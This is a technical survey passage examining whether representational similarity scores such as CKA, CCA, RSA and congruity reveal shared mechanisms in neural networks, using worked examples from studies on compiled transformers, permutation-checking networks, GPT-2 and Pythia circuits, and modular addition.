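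However, several predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that did not meet the assumptions of their proofs. Harvey and colleagues cite a study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues in which recurrent networks with different architectures solved a task with similar dynamics but different representational geometry. Ordinary training seems to remove much of the freedom to represent the same function differently, but a low similarity score between two trained networks can still reflect a difference in geometry alone.

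### Two meanings of "functional"

Braun and colleagues conclude that neither representational similarity nor functional similarity guarantees the other. This may seem to contradict Almudévar and Ortega's proof that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity.

The two papers define function differently. Suppose a third network has the original first layer but a second layer that swaps the two outputs. Its hidden representation is identical to the original's, yet it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). Braun and colleagues compare the maps that networks actually compute, so for them this is representational similarity without functional similarity.

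Almudévar and Ortega instead ask whether two representations contain the same information about the task. They require matching predictions only from perfect readouts, which extract all the available information, and not from the networks themselves. By that definition, the original and swapped networks are functionally similar, because a new readout trained on either hidden layer could produce the correct output. Both conclusions are right. A high similarity score can support a claim about what later layers could do with a representation, but finding out what they actually do with it requires examining them separately.

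Almudévar and Ortega found that representational similarity also depends on which maps between representations are allowed. An affine map reconstructs the altered network's hidden layer perfectly from the original's, while the best rotation with uniform scaling recovers only 64 per cent of the variance. The papers do agree that networks can do the same job with different representations.

### When equal outputs force similar representations

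The freedom shrinks when the outputs contain more information. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and those probabilities reveal a great deal about its last hidden layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the last hidden representation of input x and g(y) is a vector of weights for label y. Many classifiers have this form too. Comparing any label y with a fixed label y₀ gives

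log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If the hidden layer has m dimensions, m labels with linearly independent differences g(y) − g(y₀) give m equations, which determine f(x). Two models with exactly the same probabilities have the same left-hand sides in these equations. Each model's f(x) is then an invertible linear map of the same list of numbers. The two representations are therefore linear maps of each other and have a CCA of 1, although their CKA can be lower.

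The argument requires the activations and the label weights to span the whole hidden space. That rules out the idle units that Braun and colleagues added, which no label uses. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the model has hidden dimensions, so the condition is easy to meet.

The conclusion doesn't survive a small difference in probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes while their representations are far from linearly related. Suppose two models classify the same picture of a truck:

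| | Truck | Car | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | almost 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Model 2 | almost 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |

The KL divergence is only about 0.0009, because it gives little weight to improbable labels. But the first model places the picture nearer to cars, while the second places it nearer to horses. Rearranging the neighbours of every class in this way can destroy any linear relationship between the two models' representations. In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the label vectors of two such models until the KL divergence had fallen from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA stayed at about 0.001.

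A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), measures the difference in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the truck example, this distance is large because the logits for car and horse each differ by 9.2. A small logit distance does guarantee a high mean CCA, but the guarantee weakens if the logits vary little along some direction of the representation.

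KL divergence can provide a guarantee only through the logit distance:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any label. If τ is 1 in 10,000 and the KL divergence is 0.001, the bound on the logit distance is 58, which is too loose to be useful. This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to match logits resembled their teachers more than students trained with KL divergence. They also kept more of the concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher.

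A similar rearrangement occurred in ordinary training. In the 2025 study, two copies of an image network had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean CCA of only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between their output distributions was about 1.1, so the networks performed almost equally well but assigned different probabilities. The last hidden layer also had only two dimensions, which left little room for ten classes. In simpler tasks, wider networks had more similar output distributions and more similar representations. This fits the view that as real networks grow, they show less of the variation in representation that is possible for a given function.

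All of these guarantees concern the last hidden layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the extension to earlier layers as an open problem.

### Identical behaviour, different wiring

Two networks can produce identical outputs through different mechanisms. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two small systems of on–off units. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output appears two time steps later.

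In the first system, four units form a loop. Each reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on, with 78 to 85 per cent reliability. The output is the new state of unit 1. The second system is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it with about 70 per cent reliability. Its output is unit 3.

The loop also passes on its input, though less directly. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each hold the parity of three starting states (whether an odd number were on). Unit 1 then combines these three values. Unit 1's starting state enters the result three times, so it remains after the other starting states, which each enter twice, cancel out. With errors in these steps taken into account, the output equals the input 57.8 per cent of the time in both systems.

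An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at this delay cannot tell the two apart, however many trials they run. Recording one unit in the middle is enough to distinguish them. Suppose units 1 and 3 start on and unit 4 starts off. One step later, unit 2 is on 20 per cent of the time in the loop, because an even number of its inputs were on. In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1 and is on about 70 per cent of the time. He and colleagues calculate that, with a sensor that is wrong in a tenth of trials, recording one such unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four.

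The recording is informative because the experimenter knows both candidate mechanisms and what each predicts for unit 2. A similarity score doesn't use such predictions, so a low score wouldn't show what caused the difference.

Recording only some of the units can also leave the mechanism undetermined. In larger versions of the loop with two unrecorded units, He and colleagues found that recordings of any length depended only on the product of those units' fidelities (a rescaled measure of reliability). One reliable unit and one unreliable unit could therefore produce the same data as two moderately reliable ones. Setting the state of one unrecorded unit a single time was enough to remove the ambiguity.

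## Do scores reflect the inputs and the easy features more than the computation?

A change of coordinates can give a low score to networks that compute the same function. Conversely, networks that do different things can get a high score if the chosen inputs make different features look alike, or if one feature that both networks share accounts for most of the variance. A baseline from shuffled inputs doesn't remove either effect.

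### When different features sort the inputs alike

Suppose one system detects only how shiny an object is and another only its shape. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) points out that RSA will score these systems as similar if the shiny objects in the test images happen to have similar shapes, as balloons and light bulbs do. The paper calls this the mimic effect. With other images the score may fall, which the paper calls the modulation effect.

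Their simplest demonstration uses two systems with known formulas. Both take points in a plane as inputs. In one system, the similarity of two points is a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between them. In the other, it is the cosine of the angle between them, seen from the origin. The researchers drew 50 points around each of two centres.

With centres at (1, 8) and (8, 1), the distance between the centres is 9.9 and the cosine is 0.25. Both systems separate the two clusters, and their similarity tables were highly correlated. With centres at (1, 1) and (8, 8), the distance is still 9.9, but the cosine is 1 because both centres lie in the same direction. Only the Gaussian system separates these clusters, and the correlation between the two systems' tables was low, even though the systems were the same in both tests.

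### A network that looks at one pixel

Dujmović and colleagues then tried this with real networks. They trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the distances between the ten classes in its last convolutional layer. They then added a single pixel to each photograph, whose position indicated the class. In one version, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the distances between classes in the original network. In two other versions, the correlation was near zero or negative.

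Networks trained on photographs marked with a pixel classified them perfectly, but did little better than chance when the pixel was absent. The normal network ignored the pixel. On marked photographs, the RSA score between the normal network and a pixel network with matching pixel positions was almost the same as the score between two normal networks. The other two versions of the pixel network scored much lower, and all three scored low on photographs without the pixel.

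The position of the pixel made a difference, which suggests that the pixel networks' representations had changed, and not only how their classifiers used them. The networks might otherwise have kept representing the objects, since they all started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. For comparisons with brain recordings, the researchers also trained the marked-image networks from scratch. They used 3,200 images that macaques had seen and replaced the pixel with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Networks that relied on well-placed patches matched the macaque recordings as closely as a network trained on ImageNet and the unmarked images.

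The researchers fitted these positions to the target's geometry, and such a fit is unlikely to happen by accident. In a last experiment, they placed the pixels by hand to follow a hierarchy of categories. For example, pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were close together. On average across five such arrangements, the networks matched human brain recordings as well as a normally trained network did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Many features could follow the same hierarchy, since dogs resemble cats more than aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as in shape.

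Dujmović and colleagues conclude that inferring a shared mechanism from a high RSA score is probably a mistake. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they planted every confound themselves and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether similar confounds drive published results. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) provide some evidence from unaltered data. They found that a good proportion of networks' success at predicting macaque recordings came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects. Their test used prediction instead of RSA, so the problem is not limited to RSA.

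Some philosophers and psychologists hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same representational geometry represent the world alike by definition. Even so, we can't tell from the geometry whether a system uses shape or shininess, and we need to know that to make a claim about its mechanism.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

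If two photographs are nearly identical, most networks will give them similar activations, particularly in early layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, try to remove this shared influence before comparing networks:

K′ = K − αK⁰

K is a layer's table of similarities between inputs, K⁰ is the same table for the raw inputs, and α is the number that makes the squared entries of K′ add up to as little as possible. After doing this for both networks, the researchers compute CKA or RSA from the two K′ tables. (For CKA, they also remove the negative eigenvalues that the subtraction can create.)

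For example, suppose each network's table is the sum of an input part of length 3, which both networks share, and a part of length 1 that is unique to that network. If these three parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity of the two tables is 9/10. Subtracting the input part leaves only the unique parts, which have a similarity of 0.

In a demonstration with 20 photographs, Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two networks made by adding heavy random noise to a trained network's weights. The two layers had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy. After the correction, the noisy pair scored 0.43, lower than the fine-tuned pair's 0.72, as one would expect.

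The table shows how the correction affected CKA in larger tests.

| Test | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which a noisier copy of a network scored reliably lower, across 19 kinds of image corruption | 18% | 29% |
| Rank correlation with the similarity of picture types | 0.804 | 0.895 |
| Rank correlation with the similarity of languages | −0.358 | 0.924 |
| Rank correlation with accuracy gaps on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

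For the second and third tests, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on four types of picture or four languages. They expected a model to change less when the new data resembled the old. The improvement for languages is large, but each correlation depends on only four types of data, even though the researchers repeated the training ten times. The last test follows Ding and colleagues' procedure with 50 image networks, and the correction made almost no difference. The correction seems to help more with comparisons across different kinds of input than with tracking function.

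The correction also works better in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 scored higher with an ImageNet network than random networks scored with one another. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA detected either none or 28 per cent of the trained pairs, depending on how the researchers made the random networks, while corrected CKA detected all of them. In the last two blocks, neither version detected any. The researchers suggest that networks trained on different classes really differ there.

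### What the correction misses and what it removes

This correction probably wouldn't prevent the mimic effect. A single pixel has almost no influence on the overall similarity of two photographs, so K⁰ would contain little trace of the feature that the pixel networks use. Dujmović and colleagues argue more generally that researchers can only adjust for confounds they know about, and most of those in natural images are unknown.

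The correction can also remove real agreement. If two layers both pass their input on unchanged, each table K equals K⁰, so K′ is zero and there is nothing left to compare, even though the layers do the same thing. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Two networks may both preserve some similarity between inputs because their task requires it, and the correction will remove that similarity as if it were a confound.

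Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the raw inputs' table. In the fifth block, this raised the share of trained pairs detected from 4 to 78 per cent against one kind of random network, but the share stayed at zero against the other. They warn that the method discards what earlier layers have computed and eventually stops measuring functional similarity. The corrected score is therefore best reported next to the ordinary one, as a narrower measure of what two layers share beyond the similarity of their inputs.

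### Easy features take up most of the variance

A network may also represent some of the features it computes much more strongly than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other entries were ones. The networks learned to report both perfectly, including on new lists.

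The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature could predict. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments, reports that the easy feature predicted over 50 per cent and the hard one about 5 per cent. Yet shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature without affecting its other answer, and the shift needed was smaller than for the easy feature.

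Part of the gap comes from learning order, since networks learn easy features sooner. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier generally accounted for more variance.

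Some image networks with skip connections, however, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. Networks trained with a common method and with units randomly switched off also represented hard features slightly more strongly by the end of training. The experiments used small networks and artificial data, so the gap between easy and hard features may be a different size in large models.

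### How one feature can set the score

A small calculation shows what a gap of this size does to similarity scores. Each feature in it is independent of the others and equally often on and off. A network represents each feature along its own direction, with ten times as much variance for an easy feature as for a hard one, and has no other activity. If two networks share the easy feature but compute different hard ones, then

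CKA = 10² / (10² + 1²) = 100/101 ≈ 0.990

These two networks agree on their second answer only half the time, which is the rate expected by chance. The table adds three more pairs and RSA scores computed with rank correlation.

| Pair of networks | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Same easy feature, different hard features | 0.990 | 0.80 |
| Different easy features, same hard feature | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Easy and hard features, compared with the easy one alone | 0.995 | 0.89 |
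| Easy and hard features, compared with the hard one alone | 0.100 | 0.45 |

The first two pairs each share one of two features, and both would score 0.50 on either measure if the features had equal variance. The imbalance arises because CKA gives more weight to strong directions. RSA is less extreme here because it uses ranks, which don't reflect how much larger one distance is than another. With squared distances and an ordinary correlation, RSA would give the same scores as CKA.

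Lampinen and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks. Under RSA, networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained on easy tasks more than they resembled one another.

Neuroscientists often estimate the noise ceiling from how well one subject's brain activity predicts another's. This estimate misses a hard feature if two brains encode it in incompatible ways, because neither brain's activity predicts that part of the other's. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing the feature.

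### Is the low score always wrong?

Unequal variance doesn't explain why networks trained only on the same hard task differ. Lampinen and colleagues trace this partly to the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For instance, a network can find out whether exactly one of two inputs is on with either of these pairs of hidden units:

| Inputs | "At least one on", "both on" | "Only the first on", "only the second on" |
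|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

One network computes the answer by subtracting its second hidden unit from its first, and the other by adding its two hidden units. The linear CKA between these hidden layers is only 0.20. One layer has the same activations whichever single input is on, and the other has the same activations for "neither" and "both", so no map can turn either layer into the other.

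A researcher who wants to know whether the networks compute the same function would call the score misleading, but it is correct for one who wants to know whether they take the same steps. Lampinen and colleagues accept in their 2025 discussion that such differences reflect real differences in computation, and that "bias" may not be the right word for them. That defence doesn't apply to the score of 0.990 above, which is high even though the networks compute different hard features.

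Representations can reveal even less about the computation. The 2025 discussion gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The encrypted values may show no visible trace of the quantities in the calculation, even though the result is correct once decrypted.

### Choosing inputs that pull features apart

The choice of inputs can expose both problems. Suppose one network detects only colour and another only shape. On red balls and blue cubes, they sort the objects identically and have a CKA of 1. Adding equal numbers of blue balls and red cubes makes colour and shape independent, and CKA falls to 0. The shortcut tests in ReSi similarly give every network images with random clues.

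Holding a dominant feature constant also helps. If every test input has the same value of the easy feature, that feature contributes no variance, and the CKA of the first pair in the calculation falls from 0.990 to 0. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) does this with image models. When the test images cover many categories, CKA mostly measures agreement about the categories, and the models with the least capacity had the most similar representations. Using only images of dog breeds removed differences between broad categories and revealed disagreements between architectures. However, the next strongest feature, perhaps fur colour, may then dominate the score.

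Testing on several ordinary datasets is easier but less reliable, because the same features may be correlated in all of them. In a study of 64 vision models, Ciernik and colleagues found that the consistency of similarity scores across datasets depended strongly on the models' training objective. In an earlier version of their paper, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (2022), Dujmović and colleagues recommend drawing strong conclusions only if scores are high both on very different datasets and on ones designed to avoid likely confounds. Reporting these scores separately is better than averaging them, because an average would partly hide the difference between the pixel networks' high score on marked images and their low score on unmarked ones.

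To design such inputs, researchers have to guess which features might be confounded, and natural images have too many features to test them all. Dujmović and colleagues therefore also suggest "controversial stimuli", images chosen because the compared models respond to them differently. Researchers can search for these images without first knowing which feature causes the disagreement.

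## Do scores recognise a shared mechanism that was built in?

When researchers build a mechanism into a network, they know in advance what a similarity measure should detect, so they don't have to guess which features to separate. They can write a program and convert it directly into weights, or train a network until its parts behave like the program's steps.

### Turning a program into weights

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do. Select-aggregate operations choose which positions to read from and average their values, as an attention head does. A RASP program can sort a list of different numbers in two steps:

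1. For each number, count the numbers in the list that are no larger than it.
2. Move each number to the position given by its count.

For the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 3, 1 and 2, which gives 10, 20, 30.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns such programs into working transformers. The compiler draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then converts each operation into an attention or MLP block, assigns the blocks to layers in a workable order, and assembles the weights. Each variable gets its own directions in the activations, at right angles to every other variable's.

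Compiled networks are unlike trained ones, partly because most of their weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a linear map that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. A sorting network compressed this way was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. The original had one unit for each position and switched on the unit for a number's target position, while the compressed network seems to have represented the position with a single value.

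Whether this changed the mechanism depends on how finely one describes it, since both networks work out a target position and then move the number there. With ten equally common positions, the linear CKA between the ten-unit code and the single-number code is 1/√9, or 0.33. A linear map can convert the ten-unit code into the single-number code, but the best linear map in the other direction recovers only 11 per cent of the variance. Two networks that run the same program can therefore have a low similarity score if they encode its variables differently.

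Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for an interpretability method rather than a full validation.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) start from a compiled network and train a more ordinary transformer to work the same way. They use interchange interventions, which run a network on one input but replace one part's activations with those from another input.

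Suppose an algorithm computes 3x and then adds 2. For x = 1, the output is 5. If we replace the result of the first step with 15, its value for x = 5, the output should be 17. Training penalises the network whenever the same swap in the corresponding part of the network gives a different output.

This penalty doesn't stop parts outside the circuit, which is the set of parts that carry out the algorithm, from affecting the output. For example, a network could add the results of three parts that compute 3x, x and 2 − x, so that its output is always 3x + 2. If the input is 1, the output is 5. Replacing the first part's activation with its value for an input of 5 changes the output to 17, as it should. But replacing only the second part's activation in the same way changes the output to 9, although the algorithm has no such step. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalise any change in output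 when they swap activations outside the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues released 86 networks trained in this way. They trained the 16 main ones until every swap on the validation data had the intended effect, both inside and outside the circuit. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages did not change the output either, but setting them to zero sometimes changed it. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

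The training controls how each part affects the output, but not the geometry of its activations. Parts outside the circuit can carry any activity that doesn't affect the answer, and a measure that uses whole layers will include that activity. The method also matches whole attention heads and MLP layers to steps of the algorithm, so each head or layer can encode its result in different ways. These networks are therefore a harder test for a similarity measure than compiled networks, but they are still small, and each performs only one task.

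### Six ways to check a permutation

Sun and Toneva used this method to make the 600 permutation-checking networks described at the start, with 100 for each of these six algorithms:

| | First step | Remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort | Take the difference between each number and the next; check that all differences are equal |
| 2 | Sort in descending order | Add each number's position to it; check that all results are equal |
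| 3 | Sort | Interleave the list with its reverse; add neighbouring numbers; check that all sums are equal |
| 4 | Sort | Check that odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | Check whether any two numbers are equal | Add each element to the next; check that all sums are equal |
| 6 | Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list | Check whether any two counts are equal |

Lists of three numbers show how algorithms 2 and 6 differ. For the list 3, 1, 2, algorithm 2 sorts the numbers into 3, 2, 1 and adds the positions 0, 1, 2, which gives 3, 3, 3. For 1, 2, 2, it gets 2, 3, 3 and rejects the list. Algorithm 6 doesn't sort the numbers. It turns the first list into the counts 2, 0, 1 and the second into 0, 1, 1, where the repeated 1 reveals the duplicate.

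The algorithms disagree on some lists. As described, algorithm 1 would accept ten copies of the same number, because all the differences are zero.

For each algorithm, Sun and Toneva compiled a program and trained new transformers to follow it. These transformers had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads and activation vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All were at least 96 per cent accurate, but this is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of permutations among the test lists. Only about 1 in 2,756 random lists is a permutation, so a network that always answered "no" would be more than 99.9 per cent accurate on random lists. The evidence that each network follows its algorithm therefore comes mainly from the intervention training.

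### How congruity works

To compare two networks, Sun and Toneva join the activations from all layers of each network into one long vector per input. They find the linear map that best predicts the second network's vectors from the first's, and another for the reverse direction. The distance is the larger of the two errors. In the formal definition, neither map may lengthen a vector.

They don't interpret this distance on its own. Their procedure, called congruity, compares it with the distances between variants of the same network. For networks h₁ and h₂, each round has four steps:

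1. Draw two variants with the first network's algorithm, and call them h₁ and h₁*.
2. Draw two variants with the second network's algorithm, and call them h₂ and h₂*.
3. Add 1 to a running total s if h₁ is at least as close to h₁* as it is to h₂.
4. Add 1 to s if h₂ is at least as close to h₂* as it is to h₁.

After n rounds, the result is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If both networks come from the same set of variants, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If every network is closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If this happens 90 per cent of the time in one direction and 70 per cent in the other, congruity is 0.4.

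Variants can be made by changing parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour. For the permutation task, however, the variants are the separately trained transformers.

The formula can miss a difference between two algorithms, because s/n is also 1 if the first network is always closer to its own variant and the second never is. Suppose the variants of one algorithm are bunched at the centre of a square and those of the other are at its corners. If the corners are 1 unit from the centre, they are at least 1.41 units from one another. Every network, whether central or at a corner, is then closer to the central networks than to the other corner networks. Congruity is 1, although the two sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the difference.

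### High within algorithms, low between them

Congruity was high when both networks followed the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, which means that networks were closer to their own variants in about 79 per cent of comparisons. It averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, which means that they were closer to their own variants in more than 99 per cent.

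The 0.43 seems to be an average over the whole four-by-four block of results, including each sorting algorithm compared with itself. If those four values are close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms is only about 0.24. Some overlap is reasonable, because all four algorithms begin by sorting and Sun and Toneva assembled their programs from ready-made subroutines. Sun and Toneva suggest that congruity could also measure how much algorithms differ.

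The high congruity values within an algorithm are weak evidence that the distance measure works. When both networks come from the same set of variants, congruity should be near 1 for any distance, even one that returns random numbers. The low values between algorithms are more informative because they show that the distance detects some systematic difference between the sets.

Low congruity scores don't show that a single distance can tell us whether two networks share a mechanism. Suppose that variants of one algorithm are 0.2 to 0.6 apart, while networks with different algorithms are 0.5 to 0.9 apart. Most networks could still be closer to their own variants than to networks with different algorithms, which would give a low congruity, but two networks 0.55 apart could have the same algorithm or different ones.

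The experiment used only the linear-map distance, so the results also don't show how CKA, Procrustes distance or RSA would perform. Scoring all pairs of the 600 networks with each measure and comparing the measures by ROC-AUC would test this directly.

### Algorithm or origin?

The 100 variants of each algorithm all learned from the same compiled program, so they may share traits of that program that are not part of the algorithm, such as depth. A new network needs at least as many layers as the compiled one, and a program with more successive steps generally compiles into more layers. If the sorting programs have more successive steps than the counting ones, their variants will tend to be deeper, and a distance that uses all layers may reflect that difference in depth.

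Two further comparisons could separate the algorithm from such traits:

| Comparison | Congruity if the distance follows the algorithm | Congruity if it follows other traits of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, same program | High | High |
| Different algorithms, different programs | Low | Low |
| Same algorithm, separately written programs with different layouts | High | Low |
| Different algorithms, programs matched for depth and layout | Low | High |

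Sun and Toneva report results for the first two rows, where both explanations predict the same outcome. For the third row, researchers could write the same sorting algorithm in two ways that compile into different layers and use different codes for the target position. For the fourth row, they could add idle steps to the shorter program until both compiled networks had the same depth, then train the variants with the same range of architectures.

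### The same test on GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva also applied congruity to language models that learned their own mechanisms. The task was indirect-object identification: a model reads a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" and should continue with "Ann". The ground truth came from earlier analyses of GPT-2 and Pythia models, so this test depends on mechanisms that researchers inferred rather than built in.

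Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the same heads' outputs for a sentence with the names swapped. They measured distances on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, although the Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Congruity was higher than usual for two pairs from different families, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can't explain this but suggest that the heads that copy the correct name may have similar representations.

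The evidence that the families use different mechanisms is thin. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, analysed only Pythia models and compared them with published work on GPT-2 small. They found the same broad steps in both, with some heads detecting the repeated name, others signalling that the model should ignore it, and a third group copying the remaining name. One difference was that the heads that make certain names less likely work against the correct name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the repeated one.

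GPT-2 medium resembles Pythia in this respect. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all the components of GPT-2 small's circuit in the larger model, with minor differences. One of these, a head that suppresses only the repeated name, contributed more to the correct answer than any other head. This might help explain why GPT-2 medium had raised congruity with a Pythia model, but it doesn't explain the exception for GPT-2 small. It also makes model family an imperfect label for mechanism.

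The variants here share weights as well as an algorithm, so an altered copy of GPT-2 small should start out closer to GPT-2 small than any other model does. This lowers congruity for every pair of different models, which makes the high values within families stronger evidence than they look and the low value between families weaker evidence. Models in the same family also have similar architectures and training data, so a measure of family resemblance could produce the same pattern. Retrained copies would be better variants than altered ones, provided researchers first confirmed that they used the same circuit.

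In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, predicting the next token and labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, but not when it was an article or a preposition. They had expected this because they thought closing brackets and sentence endings depend mainly on grammar. Nobody has independently established whether GPT-2 uses the same mechanism for both tasks, so the experiment illustrates a use of congruity but does not validate it.

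### What the proofs assume

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds, which they present as necessary and sufficient conditions for two networks to share an algorithm. They define the distance between two algorithms using all the circuits that implement each one. For every circuit in either set, they find the nearest circuit in the other set, and the distance D is the largest of these gaps. The bounds relate D to the representation distance d:

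D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)

D ≥ (d − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)) / (L + 1)

- κ₁ and κ₂ are the greatest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm.
- ω limits how much of a circuit's relevant activity the representations miss.
- δ₁ and δ₂ limit the error when a linear map predicts a network's output from any of its layers, or the layer from the output.
- Δ limits the difference between the two networks' outputs.
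- L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change its representation.

The upper bound is useful only if each algorithm's implementations are similar to one another. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 5, the bound is at least 10 even when the representations match perfectly, so it can't rule out a large difference between the algorithms. The proof also assumes that the first network's architecture can implement the second algorithm with a representation that meets the same δ₁ condition.

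The lower bound is meant to work in the other direction, so that a large representation distance d implies different algorithms, but the assumptions prevent d from being large. One can predict the first network's output from its layers with an error of at most δ₁, replace it with the second network's output, which adds an error of at most Δ, and predict the second network's layers from that with an error of at most δ₂. Sun and Toneva prove in a lemma that d therefore can't exceed δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The numerator of the fraction is then never positive, so the bound is no stronger than the fact that a distance can't be negative.

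The δ terms are a particular problem for the permutation task. The task's output is only a yes or a no, and no map can recover a sorted list from it. A layer that contains the sorted list therefore needs a large δ, although this is the kind of layer that could distinguish sorting from counting. Representations may still separate the algorithms, as the experiments suggest, but these two bounds don't explain why.

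A third result, on congruity, is roughly that networks will usually be closer to their own variants if the variants of each algorithm are close together and the two sets are far apart. The procedure should work under this condition, but researchers would have to measure those distances to know whether a particular comparison meets it.

The theory also requires a fixed level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs always share a description, because one can describe both as a single step from input to output. In practice, the choice of variants sets the level. Algorithms 1 to 4 count as four algorithms because each variant had to follow a particular check. They would count as one if the variants only had to sort the list and then check it in some way.

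## Do scores agree with mechanisms found by analysing trained networks?

A network that learns a task by ordinary training may solve it in a way nobody would have programmed. If the network is small, researchers can work out its solution afterwards and use that as the ground truth. This ground truth depends on their analysis, so when a similarity score contradicts it, either the score or the analysis could be wrong.

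### The clock and the pizza

Much of this work uses modular addition, in which the numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit. Modulo 12, as on a clock face, 9 + 5 = 2. Networks often learn to arrange the numbers in a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies of this pattern.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of adding with such a circle. For addition modulo 12, both represent the number *a* by the angle θₐ = 30° × *a*.

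- **Clock.** The network adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
- **Pizza.** The network averages the two points on the circle and finds which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. Each line stands for one answer. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

The output scores for a candidate answer c are

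clock = cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

pizza = |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Three sums with the answer 2 show its effect:

| Sum modulo 12 | Total angle | Direction of midpoint | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 60° | 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 420°, or 60° | 210° | 1 | 0.5 |
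| 4 + 10 | 420°, or 60° | None | 1 | 0 |

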